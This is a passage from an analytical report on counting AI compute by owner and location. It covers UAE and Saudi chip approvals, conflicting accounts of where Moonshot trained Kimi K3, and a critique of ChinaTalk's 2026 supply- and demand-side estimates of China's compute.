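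### G42's break with Chinese technology

G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national-security adviser and its president's brother, controls it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42 used to work with Chinese technology firms and invest in China. One US lawmaker called for sanctions over its alleged links to Chinese businesses, including Huawei, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China*.

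In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting those ties by selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese technology. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes the change to American worries that China could get US technology through the company. Microsoft invested in April 2024. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a phrase in Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reports that the administration liked the deal because it displaced Huawei.

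G42's divestment had little effect on how much compute Chinese firms could use. Shares in a Chinese company give their owner no chips, and any Huawei equipment in an Emirati data center would have been Emirati by both location and ownership. A Chinese firm would have gained compute only by renting time on G42's machines, so the terms about customers are the part of the Microsoft deal that matters for an estimate.

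Microsoft (2024) called that part of the deal an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, which wrote it in consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and data protection, and to follow best practice in know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who controls that customer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board.

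### What the United States approved

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. G42 would build a campus of data centers there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and American companies would operate them. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), access to the computing power would go only to "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The statement does not name the approved providers or say who may rent from them. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* calls for a working group to be set up within 30 days to monitor progress.

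Saudi Arabia signed its own AI agreements with the United States in November 2025. The White House said the agreements would protect American technology "from foreign influence", according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. That month the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and for Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund. Microsoft already held licenses for chips in its own data centers in the Emirates and published the quantities.

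| Approval | Recipient | Published quantity | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | about 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents, as GB300s | about 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 GB300s | about 119,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain | up to 35,000 GB300s | about 119,000 |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud unit Core42 | no limit | unknown |

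In the last column, an A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e and a GB300 as about 3.4. The November quantities come from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Its wording is somewhat unclear about whether 35,000 is the figure for each company or the total for both, but ServerNews reads it as 35,000 each.

A license limits what a company may buy. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (The National, 2026) reports that G42's first Nvidia chips under the partnership had reached the Emirates by May 2026, half a year after the approval, but does not give the number delivered. An analyst who added all 35,000 chips to the Emirati total in November 2025 would have counted them at least several months too early.

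A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) to receive advanced AI chips in the country without a license. Everyone else there still needs one, including state-owned corporations that are not on the list. The recipient and all end users of a shipment must be approved, and BIS says its separate rules on prohibited users and uses still apply. License totals had been the best official guide to how many chips the country could have, but they no longer limit the largest buyers.

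G42's and Core42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, the two will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then. Lawyers don't know what that means, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans, which it has reportedly discussed. If it sold a majority, a count by owner would reclassify all of G42's chips from Emirati to American, although the machines and their customers had stayed the same.

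### Who checks, and what they have published

BIS monitors G42 and Humain's compliance with the November approvals and keeps an Export Control Officer in the Emirates. An officer can visit a site to confirm that the chips are there, but needs the operator's customer records to learn who rents them. The know-your-customer (KYC) commitments are supposed to keep those records accurate.

G42 is also testing a system that would go further. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a "Common Operating Picture" that uses cryptography to track every workload and token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) on a cluster. American partners would see in real time which organizations were using US-made chips. If the system works as described, it would provide the count of users that no outsider has managed to make for Malaysia.

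There are reasons to discount the description. The embassy is promoting the partnership, the system is a pilot, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, calls it voluntary. He describes only clusters that G42 owns and uses, not Microsoft's or Amazon's. Cryptography can prove which account ran a job without proving who controls the account. In Norway, such a system would presumably have listed ByteDance's subsidiary Spring as a Singapore company unless someone had checked its parent company.

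Very little has been published about the results of these conditions. The Commerce Department made its November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the possibility of publishing them as part of a clearer roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Brad Smith of Microsoft, which owns part of G42, has said that G42 made "enormous progress" on the systems it needs to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, calls Core42's arrangements the gold standard and says they include physical safeguards against diversion and controls on who can log in. Neither man said how many chips had been inspected or how many customers G42 had turned away.

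The July rule rewarded the Emirates for fighting alongside the United States against Iran, according to the Wall Street Journal report. Sheikh Tahnoon and others had also agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call that a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. None of this is evidence that G42 broke its commitments, but it makes a favorable decision from Washington weaker proof of compliance than an inspection report would be.

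### Chinese firms' compute in the Gulf

Among Chinese cloud companies, Alibaba opened a data center in Dubai in 2016, Huawei opened a group of cloud data centers in Riyadh in 2023, and Tencent announced a Saudi site in 2025. Such sites mostly provide storage, databases and web hosting, which run on ordinary processors. If an analyst converted their floor space or investment into H100e, most of the chips in the estimate would not exist.

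There is less public evidence of negotiations. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese firms' foreign leases are mainly in Southeast Asia and mentions talks about capacity in Europe. Humain reportedly plans to use Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, but it would set aside 50 megawatts for an unnamed US client from June 2027 and another 20 for its own cloud, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Those systems still depend on final agreements, and Humain has not named the customers for its cloud's 20 megawatts.

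ServerNews says that Huawei tried to sell its AI accelerators to the Emirates while US approval was uncertain. If Huawei had succeeded, anyone estimating China's compute from Huawei's production would have had to subtract those chips.

No Chinese-rented AI cluster in the Gulf is as well documented as INF Tech's racks in Jakarta, or even ByteDance's reported cluster in Johor. The evidence is too thin to rule out such clusters, but US licensing kept the number of chips in the region low, so a large Chinese tenant would have found little to rent. Before September 2025, Microsoft, one of the few companies with licenses, had the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s in the Emirates.

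That argument gets weaker as the approved chips arrive. If Chinese firms obtained a tenth of the capacity approved for G42 in November 2025, they would have about 12,000 H100e, roughly 1 percent of what ChinaTalk counts as remote access. An estimate of China's compute can reasonably count the Gulf as zero in 2026, with an error of about that size. It will need to be recalculated if G42 buys several hundred thousand chips under the July rule.

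### American compute on Gulf soil

Counting American compute by location gives the opposite error. Microsoft says its chips in the Emirates run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own Copilot assistant. Once Microsoft has shipped all the chips it has licenses for, it will have about 26,000 H100 equivalents there. This compute belongs to the Emirates if counted by location, but to the United States if counted by owner.

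The big campus in Abu Dhabi is much harder to assign to a country. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. A full gigawatt of IT power would supply about 1.3 million H100e, at the roughly 1,300 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for B300s. That is almost half of ChinaTalk's total for all of China. A Chinese analyst estimating American compute could count all of Stargate UAE or almost none of it, and could find official support for either.

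The American case for supplying the chips rests on the conditions attached. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would run the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services" from them. The Middle East Institute's memo treats Gulf partnerships as a way for the United States to increase its total compute and stay ahead of China.

The Commerce Department says that the campus would also serve users within 3,200 kilometers, nearly half of the world's population, with short delays. That is mostly inference for people in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Leaving the campus out of an estimate of training capacity would still be a mistake if OpenAI moved those users' requests there from servers in Texas and trained a model on the freed chips.

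G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI, in which governments run their own workloads and keep legal control over them. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming an American company would "fatally compromise" that pitch, because US law enforcement with a warrant can obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. G42's nationality after April 2027 is therefore useful evidence for the Chinese analyst about who could control the campus, though it is weak evidence about who uses it day to day.

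Even the size of the first phase is uncertain. The embassy says 500 megawatts would come online in 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) gives 200 megawatts and calls progress unclear, while El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* says those 200 megawatts are almost finished. At the same B300 rate, the 300-megawatt difference is about 390,000 H100e.

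The war with Iran has made the sites harder to count. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The National adds that some will be underground. Epoch AI's database already misses many sites below 100 megawatts, so smaller sites would be easier to overlook than one campus. Analysts could still look for the heat an underground hall releases, but they could no longer check their estimate against the size of the building.

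In Saudi Arabia, the chain of companies is longer. DataVolt will own and operate a site that it is developing with Humain at Neom, a planned city on the Red Sea. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts, starting in late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius would rent that capacity to its own customers, so even a public list of Neom's tenants would name Nebius but not the customers using the computing power. Humain's unnamed American client is easier to assign to a country, because a national count needs only the client's nationality.

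Emirati compute can also be located in the United States. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, plans to install 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips there and eventually 16,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). The first batch would equal about 29,000 H100e, slightly more than all of Microsoft's licensed chips in the Emirates. Once that batch and Microsoft's chips were all installed, a count by location would wrongly assign Aleria's chips to the United States and Microsoft's to the Emirates. These errors would nearly cancel, so the American total for the two companies would be within a few thousand H100e of the correct figure.

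## Moonshot and Thailand: conflicting accounts of where a model was trained

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest model whose weights were available for download, according to MGR Online's *ผ่าเบื้องหลัง Kimi K3 เขย่าโลก AI จีน สู่ข้อกล่าวหาใช้ไทยเป็นฐานขโมยสมองสหรัฐ*. By the end of the month, a White House official and two news organizations had given three different descriptions of the hardware behind it. Analysts knew roughly where the chips in the Johor and Sydney clusters were and had to work out who used them, but for K3 they have to work out where the model was trained and on which chips.

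### Three accounts of the hardware

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on July 22 that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan 2026, *White House*). GB300 servers hold B300 chips. In the same post, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on Fable's answers.

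The difference between acquiring servers and accessing them matters both legally and for counting a country's computing power. A purchase needed a US license, but as late as November 6, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. Kratsios said the GB300s that Moonshot accessed were in Thailand, but the words Stan quotes do not specify where the acquired servers were.

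About a week after his post, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, some of them Blackwells. The Information cited people familiar with the matter, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. No single supplier had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers. Its engineers then tuned the network between the data centers so that chips in different centers could exchange results.

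Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its main investors, for about 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips that train and run the Kimi models, including K3. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Alibaba called the claim that it supplied H200s "completely groundless", according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. It did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips or say which type they were. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment.

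Alibaba's denial is narrow, because the Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the weakened H20 as well as the H200. Twenty thousand H800s would equal 20,000 H100e, but 20,000 H20s would equal only 3,000. Alibaba had a particular reason to object to the H200, because the first US-licensed deliveries to Chinese buyers came that summer, probably too late to train a model that launched in mid-July.

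| | Kratsios | The Information | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | GB300 | Nvidia chips, some of them Blackwells | Hopper, reportedly H200 |
| Number | Not given | Not given | About 20,000 |
| Supplier | Not given | At least two Chinese cloud providers | Alibaba |
| Place | Thailand, for the chips accessed | Separate data centers, no country given | No country given |
| Use | "Likely" training | Training K3 | Training and running Kimi models |
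| Evidence | An official's statement | Unnamed sources | Unnamed sources |

### Which accounts can be true together

Most combinations of the three accounts are compatible. Only Kratsios named a country. "Chinese cloud providers" describes who owns the chips, and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all run cloud data centers in Thailand, so one of the providers in The Information's account could have rented Moonshot GB300s there. Alibaba's 20,000 chips could also be abroad, since the Financial Times's sources say it trains its own models in Southeast Asia.

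The Information reported only that some of the chips were Blackwells, so others could have been Hoppers. Alibaba could be one of the two providers or a third supplier. Bloomberg's reporting also supports a mixture of Hoppers and Blackwells. A person familiar with Moonshot's procurement told Bloomberg that the company could also get Blackwells through Southeast Asia, though it was unclear whether Moonshot rented them lawfully or bought them without authorization. No other source comes closer to supporting Kratsios, although the person did not name Thailand.

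The accounts conflict only if each describes the whole of K3's main training run. A single run split between Thailand and China would have been even harder to carry out than one split between Beijing and Kuala Lumpur, because a full exchange of results for a model of K3's size takes 75 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A faster private line and less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay, but data centers in the same region would suit the kind of joint run that The Information described far better. If Moonshot did use GB300s in Thailand, it more likely used them for separate work, such as experiments, an earlier model, or the later stages of training, when a developer refines a working model.

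An analyst estimating China's compute could count some chips twice by treating the three accounts as three clusters and adding up 20,000 chips from Alibaba, an unknown number of Blackwells from two clouds and another unknown number in Thailand. As with Megaspeed's chips, whether Alibaba's are in China or abroad does not change a total like ChinaTalk's, as long as they are counted once. If they are H800s and abroad, they add about 2 percent to ChinaTalk's figure for remote access.

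### What the released model reveals

The Alibaba cluster is the only one with a number, so it is the only one that allows a calculation. If the chips are as fast as H100s and run for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform

20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

That is about 1.6 times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1.

The model itself gives a second route to the number, because its design determines how much arithmetic each piece of training text needs. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it divides most of its parameters among 896 groups, or experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. MGR Online puts the parameters active at any one time at about 104 billion. A common rule of thumb is

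training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. The rule works well for DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 33 percent of what DeepSeek's reported chip-hours could have supplied at peak speed, which is an ordinary utilization rate.

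If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the rule gives 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Several quite different clusters could have performed that many.

| Cluster at 40% utilization | Operations in 90 days | Time for 1.9 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s | 6 × 10^25 | 4 weeks |
| 5,000 B200s | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7 weeks |
| 20,000 H20s | 0.9 × 10^25 | 6 months |

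The token count is a guess, and the result scales in proportion to it. The estimate also excludes experiments, failed runs and later training, which together can use more compute than the final run. Even so, it puts the main run at around 10^25 operations, which a cluster like the one Bloomberg described could have completed without any chips in Thailand. Kratsios could still be right, but K3's size and quality don't prove that Moonshot had an extra cluster abroad.

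Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27 as a 1.56-terabyte download. Nobody could tell from the weights where the model was trained, because the same program would have produced the same numbers in Bangkok, Beijing or Osaka. Someone monitoring data centers in China who saw no sign of a large training run that spring would therefore have learned little about whether Moonshot had trained a large model, since the run could have taken place abroad.

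### The official accusation as evidence

One reason to believe Kratsios is that American officials can ask Nvidia and the server makers for sales records and have intelligence that reporters lack. He was also specific about the chip and the country, which suggests he had a particular source of information rather than a general suspicion that Chinese firms rent computing power in Southeast Asia. A false claim about a friendly country would do some diplomatic harm.

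Press accounts of his post include no site, operator, number of chips or date, so outsiders cannot test the claim. His office advises on science policy, and his post on X is not a finding by BIS, which enforces the export controls. The government was also building a case against Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that Washington was considering blacklisting and sanctioning the company, according to MGR Online's *ที่ปรึกษาทรัมป์” โวยปัญญาประดิษฐ์จีน Moonshot ขโมยเทคโนโลยี AI ล่าสุดของสหรัฐฯ อ้างแอบเอามาทดสอบลับใน “ไทย*. The claim may still be true, but these are reasons to record it as an allegation, with the number of chips left blank.

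Some news reports soon dropped Kratsios's "likely". World Journal's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片* kept it, but Thairath Online reported that he had accused Moonshot of using the servers to train AI models in Thailand. MGR Online went further and named K3 as the model, although the sentence about chips that Stan quotes refers only to Moonshot's "AI models". A researcher compiling a database of training runs from press reports could easily list K3 as trained in Thailand without noting any doubt.

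China's embassy in Washington called the accusation wholly unfounded. On July 23 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson told the Americans concerned to accept reality and stop smearing China's AI industry. Neither addressed whether Moonshot used GB300s or, if so, where.

The Thai government does not seem to have answered the accusation in public. Digital minister Chaichanok Chidchob spoke by video to a Huawei conference the same week about Thailand's plans for data centers, but MGR Online's *ไชยชนก" ย้ำไทยตั้งเป้าขยายดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ทะลุ 2.8 กิกะวัตต์ ปั้นสู่ฮับดิจิทัลอาเซียน* includes no comment from him on Moonshot. Deputy Prime Minister Yodchanan Wongsawat has argued that Thailand needs to depend less on foreign technology from any country, according to Thailand NOW's *Thailand maintains neutrality as US-China AI rivalry heats up*. Given that policy, the government has little to gain from confirming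 or denying an American claim about a Chinese company.

It would not have needed a wide search, though. Chaichanok said that Thailand had 350 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025. Matching 20,000 H100s would take about 5,900 B300s, which need about 14 megawatts, or 4 percent of the Thai total. Aolani's cluster is a much smaller share of Malaysia's total. Asking the largest Thai operators a few questions might have established whether such a cluster existed, though not who was using it.

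Thailand had already come up in an inquiry into smuggling. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that OBON, a small Thai company, had channeled Nvidia chips to Alibaba in China. MGR Online's *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร?* puts OBON's purchases from the American server maker Super Micro at $2.5 billion. SiamAI, a Thai cloud company with family ties to OBON's owners, denied exporting AI servers to China, according to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*. OBON had not commented by then, according to a Thai member of parliament. No published evidence links either company to Moonshot. If the allegation against OBON is right, Thai import records don't reliably show where chips ended up, just as Malaysia's didn't for the rack in Shanghai.

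### The servers in Qingyang

The best documents about Moonshot's hardware, which came out in November, are financing records that Bloomberg obtained for 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China. According to the records, Moonshot agreed in August to rent the servers for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimated that this was about 350 percent above the American price (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

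The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a firm that mainly sells liquor, and had pledged the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a 200 million yuan bank loan. The records do not show how the liquor seller obtained the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export license for them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

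If Moonshot did sign for these servers, it did so after releasing K3, so they cannot have trained the model. They also do not confirm what Kratsios wrote about Thailand. At eight chips per server, they hold 256 chips, or about 870 H100e, a trivial number. They do make The Information's account more believable, because they suggest that a Chinese developer could rent Blackwells inside China, in small lots and at a very high price. A company that has to rent chips in such small lots has good reason to combine several suppliers.

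By late November no one, including the White House, appears to have published evidence for the Thai part of the accusation or withdrawn it. More could emerge if Moonshot goes ahead with its plan to list in Hong Kong early in 2027. DayOne's prospectus disclosed how much of its revenue came from one customer, and Moonshot's might disclose how much of its spending goes to one supplier. It is less likely to give the addresses of the data centers.

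### Talks about chips in Europe

Moonshot was short of chips for running K3 as well as for training. It stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch because it ran out of capacity, according to The Information. It served the model largely on H20s and recommended that customers who host K3 themselves connect at least 64 chips. It was also planning K4, a considerably larger model, and wanted more Blackwells to train it.

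CNBC reported that by November Moonshot was negotiating with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted them for inference but had also asked about capacity for training. At 64 chips per copy, 8,000 chips could run 125 copies of K3.

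The same chips could also train models. By ChinaTalk's conversion, 8,000 B200s equal 20,000 H100e, the same as the Alibaba cluster if it consists of H800s. A company could lease the chips for inference, train on them for three months, and switch back without any visible change to the building.

An estimate should list reported talks as a possibility but count them as zero until the parties sign a deal. These talks had little time to succeed, because BIS announced its limits on remote access ten days after Hess's article.

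### Four questions about a foreign cluster

"China trained K3 in Thailand" would be a claim about four separate matters, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Usual evidence | Thai case |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the cluster? | Sales records, company registers | Nobody has named an owner |
| Who rents it? | Contracts, invoices, customer checks | Moonshot, according to Kratsios |
| What ran on it? | The operator's or the user's records | "Likely" training, according to Kratsios |
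| Does the work belong to a state program? | Government contracts, funding, orders | No public evidence |

The Thai case doesn't settle any of these questions. Moonshot's access to the chips has the best support, because Bloomberg's procurement source independently described a Southeast Asian route to Blackwells. But even a confirmed lease would not establish what Moonshot did with the chips.

Readers often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the next. Datasection's filings, for example, answer only the first question. Moonshot's ownership is also easy to misread. MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* lists Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its investors. An investor may expect a startup to rent its machines, as Alibaba reportedly does, without deciding what the startup trains.

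### Whether a private lease is national capacity

There is a strong case for counting Moonshot's leases as Chinese compute. The model's weights and its engineers' experience reach China no matter who owned the chips. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the government would have legal means to demand a private developer's help. Estimates of American compute also include the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, though neither is a state program, so leaving out private Chinese firms would overstate the American lead.

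But a private lease gives the state much less than a domestic cluster does, since foreigners can cut it off. Sending sensitive data to a foreign data center full of American hardware would also be risky for a military developer. And Moonshot doesn't always do what Beijing would like. According to The Information, it relied on H20s to serve K3 while the government was discouraging companies from using them. Anyone can download K3, so the Chinese state gets nothing from the weights that an American company couldn't also get.

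Whether to count rented chips abroad depends on what the estimate is for. A forecast of how good Chinese models will be next year should include the leases in full. An estimate of how much computing a government could command in a crisis should count them at close to zero. An agreement that capped training runs would have to cover Moonshot whether or not it worked for the state, so inspectors would need to check who was renting the chips and what they were running, but would not need to determine whether the state controlled the company.

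## Adding it up: the 2026 estimates of China's compute

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made the fullest public attempt to count rented clusters together with the chips inside China. It worked from the supply side, counting chips by how Chinese firms got them.

| Route | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 H100e | 395,000–570,000 |
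| Smuggled into China | 452,000 H100e | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Reached remotely | 1,026,000 H100e | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The four central figures add up to 2.84 million H100e, which ChinaTalk rounds to 2.8 million. Without the chips rented through remote access, the total is 1.82 million, so including them raises it by 56 percent.

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable of the four, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue and almost every H800 or H20 that Nvidia sold went to China. It is least certain for the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. ChinaTalk guesses that about 198,000 A100s reached China. The H20 accounts for nearly half of the legal total.

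Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that Chinese companies made. The chip counts come largely from company reports, and converting Huawei's chips to H100e is the larger source of doubt. ChinaTalk used the chips' rated performance and says it is an open question how well the hardware and its software perform in practice.

The smuggling figure combines two estimates. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the median of 140,000 chips from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran its own Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the analyst gives each uncertain input a range, and a program repeatedly picks a random value from each range and computes the result, in this case 200,000 times. The spread of results becomes the range of the estimate. Running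 the program more times does not make the input ranges more accurate. After American prosecutors accused Super Micro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised one of its inputs, which increased the 2025 median by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### The remote figure and its multiplier

ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". It used another simulation, with a range for each of the large clusters that Chinese companies use abroad. The widest range belongs to ByteDance's Johor cluster with Oracle. Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia have ranges too, while INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has a narrow one because its chip count is known. ChinaTalk added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, which it drew from tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for access that nobody has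 discovered. In outline:

remote compute = (named clusters + regional allowances) × multiplier for undiscovered access

The multiplier has a large effect on the total, but little evidence supports it. If the clusters and allowances come to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the total to 840,000, and a multiplier of 2 raises it to 1.4 million. For smuggling, an analyst can at least start from the share of offenders the police usually catch. Rentals to Chinese firms led to no indictments, so analysts can't estimate a detection rate the same way. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

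A multiplier above one corrects for clusters missing from the list, but it increases the error when the list includes chips that never arrived, and the named projects have a poor delivery record. Datasection had received 384 of the 5,000 chips it ordered for Osaka when press reports said Tencent was using them. In Johor, SemiAnalysis's forecast for mid-2026 works out to about 850,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's estimate for what may be the same campus was 282,000 in January 2026. Replacing one figure with the other would change the estimate of remote compute by more than half, before any multiplier is applied.

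### What the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million implies

ChinaTalk gives its total a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The low ends of the four parts add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, which is nearly the same range.

Adding the end points of the four ranges is right only if all four estimates err in the same direction. A total of 4.8 million requires smuggling, remote access, Huawei's output and legal sales all to be at the top of their ranges. If the errors are unrelated, a high value in one part will often be offset by a low value in another. Combining the deviations as independent errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. ChinaTalk also added end points to get its smuggling range, summing the low estimates for 2024 and 2025 and then the high ones.

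The wide range may still reflect the uncertainty better. Errors in the conversion to H100e affect several parts of the estimate at once, and an analyst who is too cautious about smuggling is probably too cautious about rental too. But errors in the smuggling and rental estimates can also run in opposite directions, since a chip moved from Malaysia to China can no longer be rented in Malaysia. ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude, and the 90 percent label suggests more precision than that.

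The supply count also leaves out the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered but not received by April 2026, and it does not deduct chips that have burned out.

### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, by an author who had not seen the first total. He estimated how much work China's AI services do and how many chips that work requires.

He estimated that inference needs 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest item, at about 50,000, is business use of AI models, which he put at 40 percent of the American level. Some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000 H100e. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems. Chips that serve users are not always busy, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. He assumed they work 55 percent of the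 time, so he divided 237,000 by 0.55 and got 431,000 H100e.

He estimated training in chip-hours, starting from the figure DeepSeek reported for V3. He raised it by half because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their computing. He then scaled it up to five large labs, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military users, and added image, video and driving models and general research, for a total of about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that is active four months a year at 80 percent utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so this work would take about 128,000 H100e.

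The two pools total 558,000 H100e, which he calls the fewest chips that could do the work. He then divides that by 20 percent, his guess at the share of China's chips in use at any given moment, and gets 2.8 million H100e.

That last step counts idle chips twice. The 558,000 already contains the inference chips that stand idle 45 percent of the time and the training chips that stand idle for eight months of the year. If 20 percent is the share of the fleet that is working, only working chips belong above the line:

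total chips = chips working at a given moment / share of the fleet working

Dividing the 298 million training hours by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 34,000 working chips. Adding the 237,000 used for inference makes 271,000, and dividing that by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

The 20 percent is unlikely to be the share of purchased chips that are in service at all, a reading that would support the total of 2.8 million. Four out of five Chinese AI chips would then be in boxes, in transit or in reserve. Epoch AI's documentation of its data on AI developers uses an operational share of 69 percent for Google's chips and about 75 percent for Meta's, and both companies were also buying as fast as they could. On ChinaTalk's definition, a total of 2.8 million would require a working share of 9.7 percent, slightly below ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 percent.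 Across that range, the corrected total is 0.9 to 2.7 million, instead of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

ChinaTalk took the near-identical results of its two estimates as a hint that it was on the right track. After the correction they no longer agree, because the demand-side estimate of 1.4 million is below the supply-side range. China may have fewer chips than the supply count says, its chips may sit idle more than the demand count assumes, or the list of uses may be too short. The last explanation is the most likely, since the largest items on the list are openly guesses. The original agreement was also partly luck. If ChinaTalk had chosen 15 percent or 25 percent, both within its range, the same method would have given 3.7 or 2.2 million.

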